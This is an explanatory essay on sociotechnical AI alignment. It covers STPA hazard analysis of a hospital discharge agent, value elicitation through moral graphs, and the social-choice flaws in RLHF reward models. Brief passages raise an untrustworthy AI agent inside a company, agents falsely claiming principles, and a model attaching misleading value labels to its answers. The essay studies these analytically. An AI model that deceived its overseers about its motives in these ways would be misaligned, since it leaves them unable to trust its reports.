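Suppose the developer tests the agent on the records of 1,000 past patients, and a panel of doctors agrees with every discharge date it proposes. In use, the agent tends to propose Friday discharges, because a patient who leaves on Friday does not occupy a bed over the weekend. One Friday, 60 patients go home, and 15 of them need a nurse the next day. The town's nursing service can take on only ten new patients a day, so five of them have a care gap on Saturday.

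Each of the 60 proposals was right for its patient, the doctors had good reason to sign, and the nurses worked at full capacity. Testing the agent on more individual patients would never reveal the problem. The developer could find it by simulating a whole week in the town, but only if someone thought to include the nurses' capacity, which is in no patient's record. Analysts who had included the nursing service in the control structure would be much more likely to ask what happens when it is full.

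The unsafe actions and scenarios lead to more specific constraints:

- The agent must not propose a discharge until a relative or the nursing service has accepted the care that the patient will need.
- The nursing service must report its free places daily and be able to refuse patients.
- Whoever checks the home must sign for it separately from the doctor.
- The managers must see days of care at home alongside average stay and readmissions.
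- Families must have a telephone number, answered by someone who can send a nurse or find a bed.

Only the rule about proposals constrains the agent itself, and a developer could train and test for it. The other four are jobs for the hospital and the nursing service. The division-of-labour defence assumes that other people will do the non-technical work. A list like this specifies that work and the loss each item prevents, but it does not give those people the money or a reason to do it.

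### Trials on AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested whether STPA works for AI by applying it to three systems. The first was a Dutch linear-regression model that warns clinicians when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, so that they can start tests earlier. The researchers met its development team and worked mainly from a published article. The second was a Canadian reinforcement-learning system that sets insulin doses without a human in the loop, which they studied by meeting monthly with two researchers over eight months. The third was image generators that artists use for storyboards, for which they ran eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

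They found that the steps of STPA can be applied to AI but need adapting, and they wrote a guideline called PHASE that explains how. In their experience, the analysis helped them detect hazards that build up from separate small issues, make social causes of harm explicit, and trace each harm to somebody who could reduce it. It also supported monitoring after release. These are the researchers' own reflections, so the study is better evidence that analysts can apply STPA to AI than that STPA finds more hazards than other methods.

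Loss scenarios are especially hard to write for opaque models, because analysts have to ask which false beliefs might lead a controller to act unsafely. Engineers can read the logic of an aircraft's brake controller from its design. Analysts can list mistaken assumptions that a large language model might make, but they have no reliable way to look inside it and see which ones it does make. Technical research on interpreting models would strengthen this part of the analysis.

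de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, started from what a city tells the public. Dutch municipalities publish registers of the algorithms they use, and one city's register listed 18 systems in operation. The researchers chose Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. They held interviews, surveys and mapping workshops with eight people from the municipality, civil society organisations and the offices of municipal ombudsmen, who mediate between citizens and the city. The participants' maps of the system then fed into an STPA.

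The analysis identified hazards that the researchers could not have seen from the register alone, including the denial of benefits, a gradual decline in the system's performance, and citizens being unable to contest a wrong decision. Avola is a good test of Leveson's argument because it is not a machine-learning model. It applies written law as explicit rules, and legal experts check the result, so its specification is about as clear as a specification can be. Being unable to contest a wrong decision would harm a citizen even if the rules were coded perfectly. However, the study identified possible hazards and did not set out to count them in practice. The researchers also did not interview Avola's developers, and ombudsmen and civil society groups stood in for benefit claimants.

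In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a published outline of how an AI company might guard against an untrustworthy agent of its own. He found that STPA could identify causes of hazards that unstructured analysis may miss, and recommended that companies try it on a real system.

Leveson and Thomas make a much stronger general claim, that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that traditional methods found, and many more. But they invented the method, and the evidence they cite consists of presentations at MIT workshops on STPA.

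### Hazards that people already knew about

STPA helps most when nobody has noticed a hazard, but Kroll and colleagues argue that someone often has. They reviewed research on disasters such as the Challenger space shuttle explosion and found that people had typically known about the risks beforehand but had not acted on them, for social, political and economic reasons. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the shuttle's rubber seals could fail in the cold.

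In their account of the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing, under business pressure, suppressed much of the safety work on a new subsystem and argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was enough evidence of its safety. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not learn about, and fatal crashes followed. A company that offers a model's good record in one product as evidence of its safety in another makes a similar argument. Their AI example is a model that American healthcare providers used to allocate extra care. Its developers used the cost of past treatment as a measure of how ill patients were. Because Black patients spend less on care for the same conditions, the model underestimated their needs, although its developers had been worried about bias.

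Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety posts, rewards for habitual critics, and records that trace each requirement to someone responsible for it. These proposals are sensible, but evidence from disasters cannot show how well they work, because organisations that avoided disaster may have ignored just as many warnings. Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk "from AI" itself, as distinct from the risks of particular deployed systems. Their evidence does not support this, since we can learn little from past shuttle and airliner accidents about AI agents that pursue their own aims.

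These findings suggest that the hospital's managers could commission an excellent STPA, read about the care gaps, and still keep the target because the hospital's figures look good. The control structure would then need an insurer or regulator above the managers that also receives the figures on care at home and can insist on a change.

### Losses, costs and false assurance

STPA starts from a list of losses, so it is easiest to use where people agree on what counts as one. Rismani and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally applied it to technologies where people do agree, since nobody disputes that a plane crash is a loss, whereas the harms of AI are contested. The handbook allows management, regulators or customers to define the losses. If the hospital's managers had written the list alone, they might have left out relatives' income, and nobody would have looked for threats to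 it in the later steps. Leaving a group's losses off the list can have much the same effect as leaving the group out of the agent's objective.

Still, writing the list of losses takes less agreement than choosing a target for the agent. Relatives can add a loss without first persuading the managers that it matters more than empty beds. The disagreement comes when the constraints conflict. When the wards are full, keeping a patient whose home is not ready means turning somebody else away, and the analysis cannot determine which of them should have the bed. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) write in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that engineers can inform decisions about how much risk is acceptable but cannot settle them, because the questions are partly moral and political.

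The method also takes expert time, though Leveson and Thomas say it costs much less than traditional techniques. Mylius says that analysts can start with the most serious losses and reuse parts of the work, and that someone already trained in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. He cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of its services. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate is encouraging, but it was made in hindsight, and John Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, also co-wrote the report on the pilot.

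The expense is easier to justify for an insulin pump than for a chatbot that ten thousand small organisations have adapted to their purposes. A housing association cannot spare two engineers for five months, but its supplier could prepare an analysis for a typical landlord, and the association could check the parts that differ, such as how its dispatcher treats the assistant's flags. Somebody would have to require or fund this work.

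A completed STPA can also give false confidence. Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but the proof covers only the types. Analysts can fill in every box of the table and still miss a specific scenario. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often perform risk-management activities as ends in themselves, and STPA could easily become one of these. Dulac and colleagues concede that it is usually impossible to predict every accident scenario in a complex system, and they recommend measures that work whatever the cause. Ships carry lifeboats, for example, although nobody can list all the ways a ship might sink. The hospital's telephone line would serve the same purpose, because a family could use it to report a care gap the analysts had not foreseen.

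## Proposals to align AI systems and institutions together

A hazard analysis can show a hospital's managers that their target harms patients' families, but it doesn't change the managers' incentive to keep that target. Some researchers therefore want to change AI systems and the institutions around them together. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest proposal, which is to simultaneously align AI systems and institutions with what people value. The "stack" runs from a single person, through the AI system and the company that operates it, up to markets and governments. Three of the paper's core authors work at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit research group.

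Like Korinek and Balwit, these proposals start from the claim that an AI system perfectly aligned with its operator can still harm other people, as the hospital's agent did. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives another example, a model that faithfully helps a political party win votes. Under competitive pressure, it may produce campaigns so persuasive that the public can no longer reason well about politics. Every party gets the help it asked for, and no party gains by holding back alone.

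### From friendship to quarterly revenue

Edelman and colleagues' main example is social media. A user wants meaningful connection with other people. The recommender system that chooses which posts she sees measures this as engagement, the company measures it as daily active users, and the market measures it as quarterly revenue.

Suppose two people each spend 40 minutes a day on the same social network. One arranges to meet an old friend, while the other reads strangers' quarrels and regrets it. The company counts both as daily active users, and advertisers pay the same for each. If a redesign keeps the first person scrolling for ten more minutes, so that she never arranges the meeting, none of these figures falls.

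Edelman and colleagues give three reasons why such failures happen and persist. First, incentives at one level distort values at another, as in this example. Second, collective goals become hard to express. Once politicians and parents argue about test scores, nobody proposes that schools should produce creative or well-rounded citizens. Third, people cannot renegotiate the rules fast enough, because elections and regulation take years while technology changes much faster. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* extends the argument to health care, where a patient's wish to be well turns into billable procedures.

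The first reason combines two problems. The company may not know that the second user regrets how he spends his evenings, or it may know and have no motive to act. A better record of what people value would help the company learn this but would not give it a motive to act.

### Preferences, text and thick models

Edelman and colleagues compare three ways to represent values. A *preference* model ranks or scores outcomes, as RLHF does when it learns from raters' comparisons. *Values as text* means written principles, such as a constitution or a prompt, with no rules about what counts as a value or how values relate to each other. A *thick model of value* adds such rules and records why people hold a value. Edelman and colleagues liken it to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but not what they say.

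They set three requirements for any representation that institutions and AI systems are to share.

| Requirement | Preferences | Values as text | Thick models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate values from fads, addictions and outside pressure | A compulsive choice looks the same as a considered one | Slogans get in as easily as values | Rules about what counts as a value screen out the rest |
| Represent shared values and norms | Bowing or voting becomes a private payoff | Groups agree on vague lines such as "The AI should be fun" | Norms keep their link to the community that practises them |
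| Carry over to new situations | A ranking contains no reasons | A model has to reinterpret "be helpful" each time | Recorded reasons guide the extension |

The last column describes aims more than achievements. Edelman and colleagues themselves list "still mostly theoretical" and "few existing implementations" among the problems with thick models.

The case against relying on preferences is strong. Someone who ranks career above family has the same preference ranking whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Economists can discard choices made under addiction or with poor information, but deciding which to discard requires a view about what is good for people, which the ranking cannot provide.

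The argument against specifying values in text is weaker. Edelman and colleagues imagine a student who asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam. An instruction to be helpful could justify giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts. This is a fair criticism of a short list of principles, but a longer text can include rules about how values relate. Claude's constitution, for example, ranks ethics above helpfulness. The best-developed thick model also consists of short texts that a language model has to interpret, so it differs from a detailed constitution only in degree.

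### Values as what people attend to

That model comes from Klingefjord and colleagues (2024), who adopt the philosopher Charles Taylor's account of values as criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental". If you are picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, you check that it is open and quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something you care about for its own sake.

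To make values specific, they ask people what they pay attention to when making a choice, and call each answer an *attentional policy*. They define a value as a set of non-instrumental attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. Two people who both prize honesty may therefore hold different values, if one attends to the limits of her evidence and the other to whether his words match what he feels.

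The method, Moral Graph Elicitation, has three stages.

1. *Interview.* A participant picks a difficult question that somebody might ask ChatGPT, such as how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 asks what the answer should take into account. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks what good thing the slogan protects, or asks for a story from the participant's life. It then writes a *values card* with a title and a list of attentional policies, which the participant can correct. Software merges cards that express the same value.
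2. *Comparison.* GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who moves from one value to another. Participants say whether that person became wiser. A value counts as wiser in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because it clarifies what mattered in the old value or balances it against something else.
3. *Graph.* If a majority agrees, the researchers draw an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one and label it with the context. The cards and arrows together form the *moral graph*.

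In the parenting case, participants agreed that moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity was a gain in wisdom when the child's motivation was the issue. Both values aim at a sense of achievement, and igniting curiosity is more effective at producing it. Participants did not rank igniting curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment, because these concern different goods.

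To find the wisest values, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders designed to rank web pages. It gives a value more weight if the values pointing to it have a lot of weight. If participants judge value A wiser than each of three others, and value D wiser than A, then three arrows point to A and only one points to D. With PageRank's usual settings, A scores about 0.34 and D about 0.38, because D receives most of A's weight. An insight that few people began with can therefore rank highest, but D's lead in this example depends entirely on one arrow.

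### What 500 Americans produced

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans chosen to be representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants worked on three deliberately divisive questions, about abortion, parenting and the weapons carried by the rioters of 6 January 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes. The result was a graph of 85 values linked by 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, which the researchers ignored.

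About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, even though most values did not win. For comparison, the researchers ran two studies of 300 people each with the public-input method behind Collective Constitutional AI, in which people propose principles and vote on them. The moral graph scored higher on every survey question the researchers considered relevant. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, which reports on the same trial, 75% of participants also gained substantial respect for people on the other side of politics.

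Evidence about the quality of the graph is thinner. Each participant judged three stories, for 1,500 judgements in all, so the arrows in the graph rest on an average of at most 15 judgements each. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they do not know by how much. They could test this by having GPT-4 write the same stories in reverse and seeing how many participants approved of those too.

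The researchers also wanted to know whether the values of people with relevant expertise would rise in the ranking. In 60 conversations, a participant mentioned having or considering an abortion. The most common value among these participants, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people's judgements came in, but fell slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. They had hoped for this result, but it covers only one value on one question.

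To test whether values carry over to new situations, participants were shown cards from their own question mixed with cards from the other two. They endorsed cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and the others 38.3%. But software had already selected cards that resembled each participant's own value, so the cards they saw from the other questions were the ones most likely to fit.

None of these results concern how an AI system behaves. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for later work.

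### What has followed

The next step was to train a model. Klingefjord's funding proposal, *Wise AI*, promised an open model, a dataset, an evaluation by crowd workers and an academic paper within four to six months. The model and datasets appeared in 2024. The Meaning Alignment Institute made the model, *WiseLLama-8B*, by fine-tuning Meta's small Llama 3.1 model on synthetic conversations. A chain of prompts identified the attentional policies for each conversation, so the training data did not come directly from the 500 participants. The model's documentation has no evaluation results and states that there is no accompanying paper, and the grant's final report gives no findings. So there is still no published evidence that a model trained on a moral graph serves people better than one trained in the usual ways.

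Edelman and colleagues describe five applications, which are at different stages:

- *Assistants that look after their users' values.* If a user asks for help with her health, the assistant would find out whether she wants vitality and enjoyment or better test results. The interview method exists, and WiseLLama is an early attempt at a model that reasons with attentional policies. Nobody has shown how to tell real help with a user's values from subtle manipulation, which the authors list as an open question.
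- *Agents that understand norms.* Researchers have built simulated agents that learn a group's norms by looking for behaviour that individual desires don't explain. The proposal is to give this ability to agents such as content moderators, which now may ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.
- *Agents that negotiate for mutual benefit.* Agents would commit themselves to values as well as to terms, so that the other side could trust them in situations the contract doesn't mention. This is a proposal, and the authors ask how anyone could stop an agent from falsely claiming to have principles. Edelman also discussed a "super negotiator" project for contracts with the podcaster Jim Rutt.
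- *Markets that pay for human benefit.* An AI intermediary would buy services for many people at once and pay providers according to results. Outcome-based contracts already exist in a few industries, and the institute has planned a trial of the AI version.
- *Democratic regulation at the speed of AI.* AI representatives would use a moral graph to work out what their constituents would accept, and would negotiate in real time, for example over a building project that displaces residents. The only part that exists is the method for making the graph.

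The programme is also small. Shallow Review's *Aligning to context* estimates that it occupies about five full-time researchers.

### Rules under which self-interest does no harm

Zhang and colleagues, whose rule for cutting a cake made two greedy agents share it equally, combine the technical and sociotechnical framings without recording anyone's values in detail. They rely on incentive compatibility, meaning that the rules make each participant do best by acting on its true interests. Their standard example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If a painting is worth 10 to you, bidding 12 instead of 10 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 10 and 12, and then you overpay. Bidding 8 changes it only when the highest rival bid is between 8 and 10, and then you lose a bargain. Bidding 10 is therefore at least as good as any other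 bid.

Zhang and colleagues treat an AI agent's reward function as private information, like a bidder's valuation, and want software to search for suitable rules. They also propose using contracts, which can change what an agent gains from its actions, and Bayesian persuasion, which controls the information an agent receives so that the agent's best choice is also the one people want.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism extends the auction to group decisions by charging each participant for the loss its presence causes the others. Suppose that freeing a bed one day early is worth 300 to the hospital, and that a day of care at home would cost a patient's daughter 200 in lost wages. Both do best to report these values honestly, so the patient goes home and the hospital pays 200. The money goes to whoever runs the mechanism, and the daughter gets nothing, because she would have a reason to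 exaggerate if she were paid whatever loss she reported. If the day would cost her 400 instead, the patient stays in hospital and she pays 300 for preventing the discharge.

Both decisions maximise the total gain, but most people would find the second payment outrageous. Whether families should have to pay to keep a patient in hospital is a question about rights, and the designer of the rules has to answer it before applying the mathematics. Once that choice is made, incentive compatibility works well for getting participants to behave honestly.

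The rules also have to bind the agents. Having one agent cut a cake and the other choose first works only if neither can take both pieces. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes AI agents that bid virtual money for the chance to act and learn to divide up work in mathematics, finance and hardware design. This is evidence that market rules can coordinate agents inside an environment their designers control, but it provides little evidence about agents that could break the rules, or about the people with conflicting interests they might represent.

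### Managing disagreement without settling it

The moral graph depends on people agreeing about which changes in values are improvements, even if they disagree about which values to hold. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and five co-authors argued in 2025 that AI developers should not count on such agreement. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people would arrive at a single ethics if they talked long enough under ideal conditions. They treat lasting disagreement as normal and worry that a one-size-fits-all AI will provoke resistance and erode trust in institutions.

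The appropriateness framework has four principles. An AI system should fit its behaviour to the context, communities should be able to customise it, and it should keep adapting as norms change. Authority over it should be spread among several centres, which political scientists call polycentric governance. The framework treats alignment as a way to manage conflict, so that people can live with a common technology without first sharing values.

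This approach suits cases in which communities can each follow their own norms. A church and a student union can each run an assistant that talks about abortion as its members prefer. The approach is harder to apply to the young Christian woman in the moral graph study, who asks whether to have an abortion and may belong to both groups, because somebody has to decide whose norms the assistant will follow with her. It also doesn't help much when one decision binds everyone, as when two towns with different ideas about family duty share a hospital that can give its last bed to only one patient.

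The two approaches differ less in practice than in theory. The moral graph attaches each comparison to a context, and Klingefjord and colleagues left out conflicts participants could not resolve, about 4% of cases. They say that a cycle in the graph may mean people need separate, personalised models. The important difference is that, by default, Klingefjord and colleagues look for a wiser value that both sides can accept, while Leibo and his co-authors look for an arrangement that still works if there isn't one.

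### Who decides what counts as a value

Any thick model needs a rule for what to leave out. Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social or political arrangement over another, and their interviewer looks for a more personal value underneath it. Stating such a rule at least gives critics something to examine. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* points out that researchers often try to align AI with human values without specifying what they mean by them.

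One participant began by saying that abortion is murder. After several questions, the chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users keep to their beliefs. She accepted it for Christians only, because encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their faiths would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card would not guide conversations with all users, although the institute's stated aim was a single model that would work for people across the political spectrum. It then thanked her for submitting the card, which does not include her condition. The winning value in her part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", concerns each person's own relationship with faith and conscience, which is close to the view she had objected to.

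One assistant can serve people of many faiths only if someone refuses such a condition, and participants who started out ideological felt as well represented as the others. But the filter also removes claims that institutions need to hear. It would remove a daughter's claim that hospitals should not shift care onto families without asking, because she is defending one social arrangement over another. The interviewer would ask what she attends to in her own choices, and might write a card about noticing when a carer is exhausted. That card would improve a chatbot's advice to carers, but the hospital would learn nothing from it about her objection. This is a serious loss for full-stack alignment, which is supposed to carry what people care about up to institutions.

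### Why an institution would agree

Edelman and colleagues mainly propose market intermediaries to deal with institutions that profit from the present arrangement. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* describes an AI agent that would interview many consumers about what they hope to get from a service, group those with similar needs, and offer providers a contract that pays between a minimum and a maximum price, depending on how well the consumers do. A large company has no reason to negotiate a special contract for one customer who pays $20, but 100,000 such customers together bring in $2 million.

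Some industries already pay for outcomes. Airlines pay maintenance firms for aircraft that can fly on schedule, and some insurers pay health providers according to patients' health. The institute says that such contracts exist only where people can measure the benefit and assess it cheaply, and where buyer and seller have equal information about it. It expects AI to extend these conditions to things like friendship. A reader replied that outcomes often depend on things the provider can't control, such as whether a gym's members exercise.

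The proposal is least suited to the cases where it would be most important for full-stack alignment. Social networks earn most of their money from advertisers, so users would have to start paying before they could pool their payments and threaten to withhold them. An intermediary for patients would also overlook their families unless the contract included them. The institute therefore wants intermediaries to cover related people's outcomes together, but this makes the contract riskier for the provider. Edelman and colleagues also suggest higher taxes on economic activity that harms people or has little to do with them. Such taxes would change companies' motives directly, but would require a government willing to impose them.

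The Meaning Alignment Institute has tried to test the idea. Its *AI-driven market alternatives for a post-AGI world* describes a trial in which an AI would spend $20,000 on behalf of 200 people, to see whether it served them better than their ordinary spending. One risk the team lists is that existing market incentives may prove too resilient even if the trial succeeds. In August 2025 the institute asked for testers for a social app connected with this research, but the posts it listed in April 2026 included no results. A successful trial would show that people like the service, but not that a company earning billions from engagement would accept the contract.

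### What the proposals need from the model

A moral graph is a target for training, and a developer still has to make a model pursue it. WiseLLama marks the parts of its answers that particular values inspired, and its documentation presents these marks as a view into the model's decisions. But the model generates the marks as part of the same output, so it could learn to attach the right value to an answer it produced for some other reason. Detecting this would require the research on motives that the narrow framing prioritizes.

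These proposals also give AI systems more work than ordinary regulation does. AI interviews the participants, writes the stories, assesses whether a service helped, and, in the most ambitious application, represents citizens. Each job gives the AI a new principal whose interests it could fail to serve. If providers learned to please an AI assessor, for example, its assessments would have the same problem as the engagement figures.

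These proposals can be tried before the narrow problem is solved. GPT-4 was good enough to interview 500 people, who could correct their own cards, and an intermediary could begin with small contracts that people check by hand. Reliable motives matter more as people check less of an AI's work. An AI representative that bargained for a town faster than its officials could follow would need them more than the hospital's agent does, because the town might learn what it had conceded only after construction had begun.

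## Can the choice of values be separated from the engineering?

The division-of-labour defence and the proposals to record people's values in more detail both assume that one group can choose the values and another can train a model to pursue them. If the training method limits or changes the values a system can have, the two groups can't work independently.

### Six possible targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI agent could be aligned with. Suppose a man tells a shopping agent to halve his grocery bill.

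| Target | What the agent does | Gabriel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Buys half as much food | Literal obedience can defeat the purpose |
| Expressed intentions | Finds cheaper versions of the same meals | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | Keeps the beer he always buys and drops the vegetables he throws away | Choices reflect addiction, malice and low expectations |
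| Informed preferences | Buys what he would choose if he knew the facts and reasoned well | A well-informed, rational person can still want to do harm |
| Interests | Buys what is good for him, whether he likes it or not | Something can be in his interest and still be wrong, such as stealing |
| Values | Does what it morally ought to do, by his or his society's standards | People disagree about the standards and about who should set them |

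Christiano's intent alignment belongs in the second row. Its defenders can say that intentions leave more for the person to decide than interests or values do, but that is a normative reason for preferring one target to another. Gabriel thinks none of the first three targets is enough on its own. He prefers principles that let people direct an agent within moral limits, such as John Stuart Mill's rule that people may do as they wish unless they harm others. Klingefjord and colleagues say Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to use, so they built a more detailed one.

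In practice, developers rely heavily on the third row, although *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are insufficient.

### The simple thesis

The "simple thesis" is Gabriel's name for the view that engineers can solve the technical problem first and people can load whatever values they like later. Some who hold this view conclude that the philosophical questions can wait.

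His main objection comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Act utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, has the same form, so he expected it to be easier to build into such an agent than other moral theories. But if a patient has a right to refuse an operation, no amount of benefit to other people outweighs the refusal. An agent that adds everything into one score will override the refusal once the benefits are large enough. Theories that judge an action by the reasons people could accept for it require even more, because the machine has to understand what a reason is.

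Some researchers hoped to avoid these problems by having an agent infer values from what people do. Gabriel replies that somebody must still decide whose behaviour the agent should learn from and whether to leave out people who behave appallingly. Even perfect data on people's behaviour would not establish how they ought to act.

He concludes cautiously that it "seems possible" that the methods influence which values engineers can encode, and he keeps the simple thesis as something to aim for, because a technology compatible with many values would be good. Part of the argument is also out of date. Language models can discuss reasons, and developers now write down which rules take priority over others, but much of the models' training still reduces to a single score. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) distinguishes trade-offs, where more of one good can make up for less of another, from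 vetoes, where safety or the law rules out a request however helpful the answer would be. It recommends enforcing the vetoes before optimising anything else, and testing whether they hold under pressure.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Better evidence against the simple thesis comes from the mathematics of the reward model, the part of RLHF that learns to score answers from raters' comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when ratings depend on hidden context, meaning something the reward model never sees, such as who the rater is, the model ranks answers by the Borda count. This voting rule gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

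Suppose 100 raters judge three answers. Sixty rank them A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Borda total | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 | 1.24 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 | 1.55 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Sixty raters prefer A to B and sixty prefer A to C, so A wins a majority vote against each rival. B still gets the most points. The last column shows the scores from fitting the standard reward model to equal numbers of each comparison, with C's score fixed at zero. This model predicts that about 58% of raters will prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

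B may well be the better choice, since everybody ranks it first or second, while forty people rank A last. A developer who wanted an assistant that few people object to might choose the Borda count deliberately. But a developer who follows the standard recipe gets the Borda count without having chosen it, and the legislators or customers who were supposed to choose the values don't know there was a choice.

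The rule also gives influence to whoever decides which answers the raters see. Without C, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40. All 100 raters think C is worse than B, yet its presence changes the winner. This violates one of Arrow's conditions for a reasonable voting method, which requires the collective choice between A and B to depend only on how people rank those two. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) applies Arrow's conditions to human feedback.

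Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the sixty pretend to prefer C to B, the totals become A 120, C 100 and B 80, and A wins. The forty, who like A least, could respond by also pretending to prefer C to B. C would then win with 140 points, even though every rater prefers B to C.

### Comparisons omit how much people care

In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to say less about them. Suppose 80 students each lose 1 unit of benefit by reading about the grants and 20 students each gain 30. Including the information adds 600 − 80 = 520 units in total, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out.

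Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fixed method that sees only comparisons can recover the average benefit in every case, however much data it has. Grietzer suggested that some values might be hard to load under some training methods but gave no example. This result provides one, since a developer who collects only comparisons cannot guarantee a model that ranks answers by their average benefit.

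A defender of separation can reply that the developer should collect numerical scores instead. If people report their scores honestly, and one person's 30 means the same as another's, least-squares regression does converge on the average. Different people can then still choose the values and do the engineering. But whoever chooses the values has to do so before the engineers collect their data, whereas under the simple thesis that choice could have come last.

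The hidden voting rule also has practical effects. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part separately and on both together, then gave the models pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into doing harm.

| Reward model | Scored the harmful answer higher | Picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
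|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness ratings only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard method | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious method | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious method learns a range of possible scores for each answer and judges the answer by the bottom of that range, so an answer that is excellent by one standard and terrible by the other does badly. Giving a strong objection more weight than strong approval is also a value judgement, but a developer has to make this one knowingly, and could let somebody else make it.

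### Agreement that training can lose

Real reward models cannot give every answer any score they like. They have to generalise from features of the answers, and this causes a different kind of failure. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied reward models whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and assumed that each rater also judges by some such sum. They tested the standard training method against two axioms, or basic requirements, from the theory of voting:

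- *Pareto optimality*: if every rater prefers one answer to another, the reward model should too.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majority's choices on all the pairs fit together into one ranking, the reward model should produce that ranking.

The reward model in the Borda example breaks the majority requirement, because it ranks the answers B, A, C while the majorities rank them A, B, C. It respects unanimity, as the Borda count always does when scores are unrestricted. Ge and colleagues proved that the standard method can break both requirements when scores are weighted sums.

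*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how a reward model can misrank answers even when it learns from a single rater. Suppose she cares about courtesy twice as much as completeness and compares three answers. The first is far more complete than the other two. The second is very slightly more courteous than the third and less complete by the same tiny amount, so she prefers the second to the third. The reward model has a limited total weight to divide between the two features. Two of its three comparisons depend on the large difference in completeness, so it minimizes its total error by putting nearly all the weight on completeness. It then scores the third answer above the second, contradicting her preference. With many raters, disagreement can impose a similar limit on the weights, because large scores increase the error when raters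 contradict each other.

When written principles are treated as the voters, as Hollender and Kraiczy do, an answer that is less helpful and more toxic than another can still earn a higher reward. They prove that this problem persists for more flexible reward models, both polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width. They also show that better data can restore unanimity for weighted sums, under further assumptions, if the training comparisons cover every direction evenly and are of equal size, but the majority requirement can still fail. Ge and colleagues instead designed a voting rule that satisfies both axioms, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates them less often than the standard method on synthetic and real data.

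Engineers can enforce the unanimity axiom without consulting anybody about values, because a reward model that reverses a unanimous preference is defective by everyone's standards. Such a reversal is a good example of a purely technical alignment problem. The majority axiom is contestable, because many people would prefer B, the answer nobody hates, so an engineer who enforces it has taken sides. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. The proofs show that such failures can occur, but not how often a chatbot's reward model overrules its raters.

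### Whether preferences are the right material

Tan Zhi-Xuan, a co-author of the full-stack alignment proposal, and three colleagues make a more basic objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which assumes that preferences represent human values adequately, that rational people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that AI should therefore be aligned with those preferences. They argue that preferences don't capture the meaning of values, that some values can't be compared on a common scale, and that a rational agent need not maximise anything. If they are right, a developer who represents people's values as a single score has already taken a position in moral philosophy.

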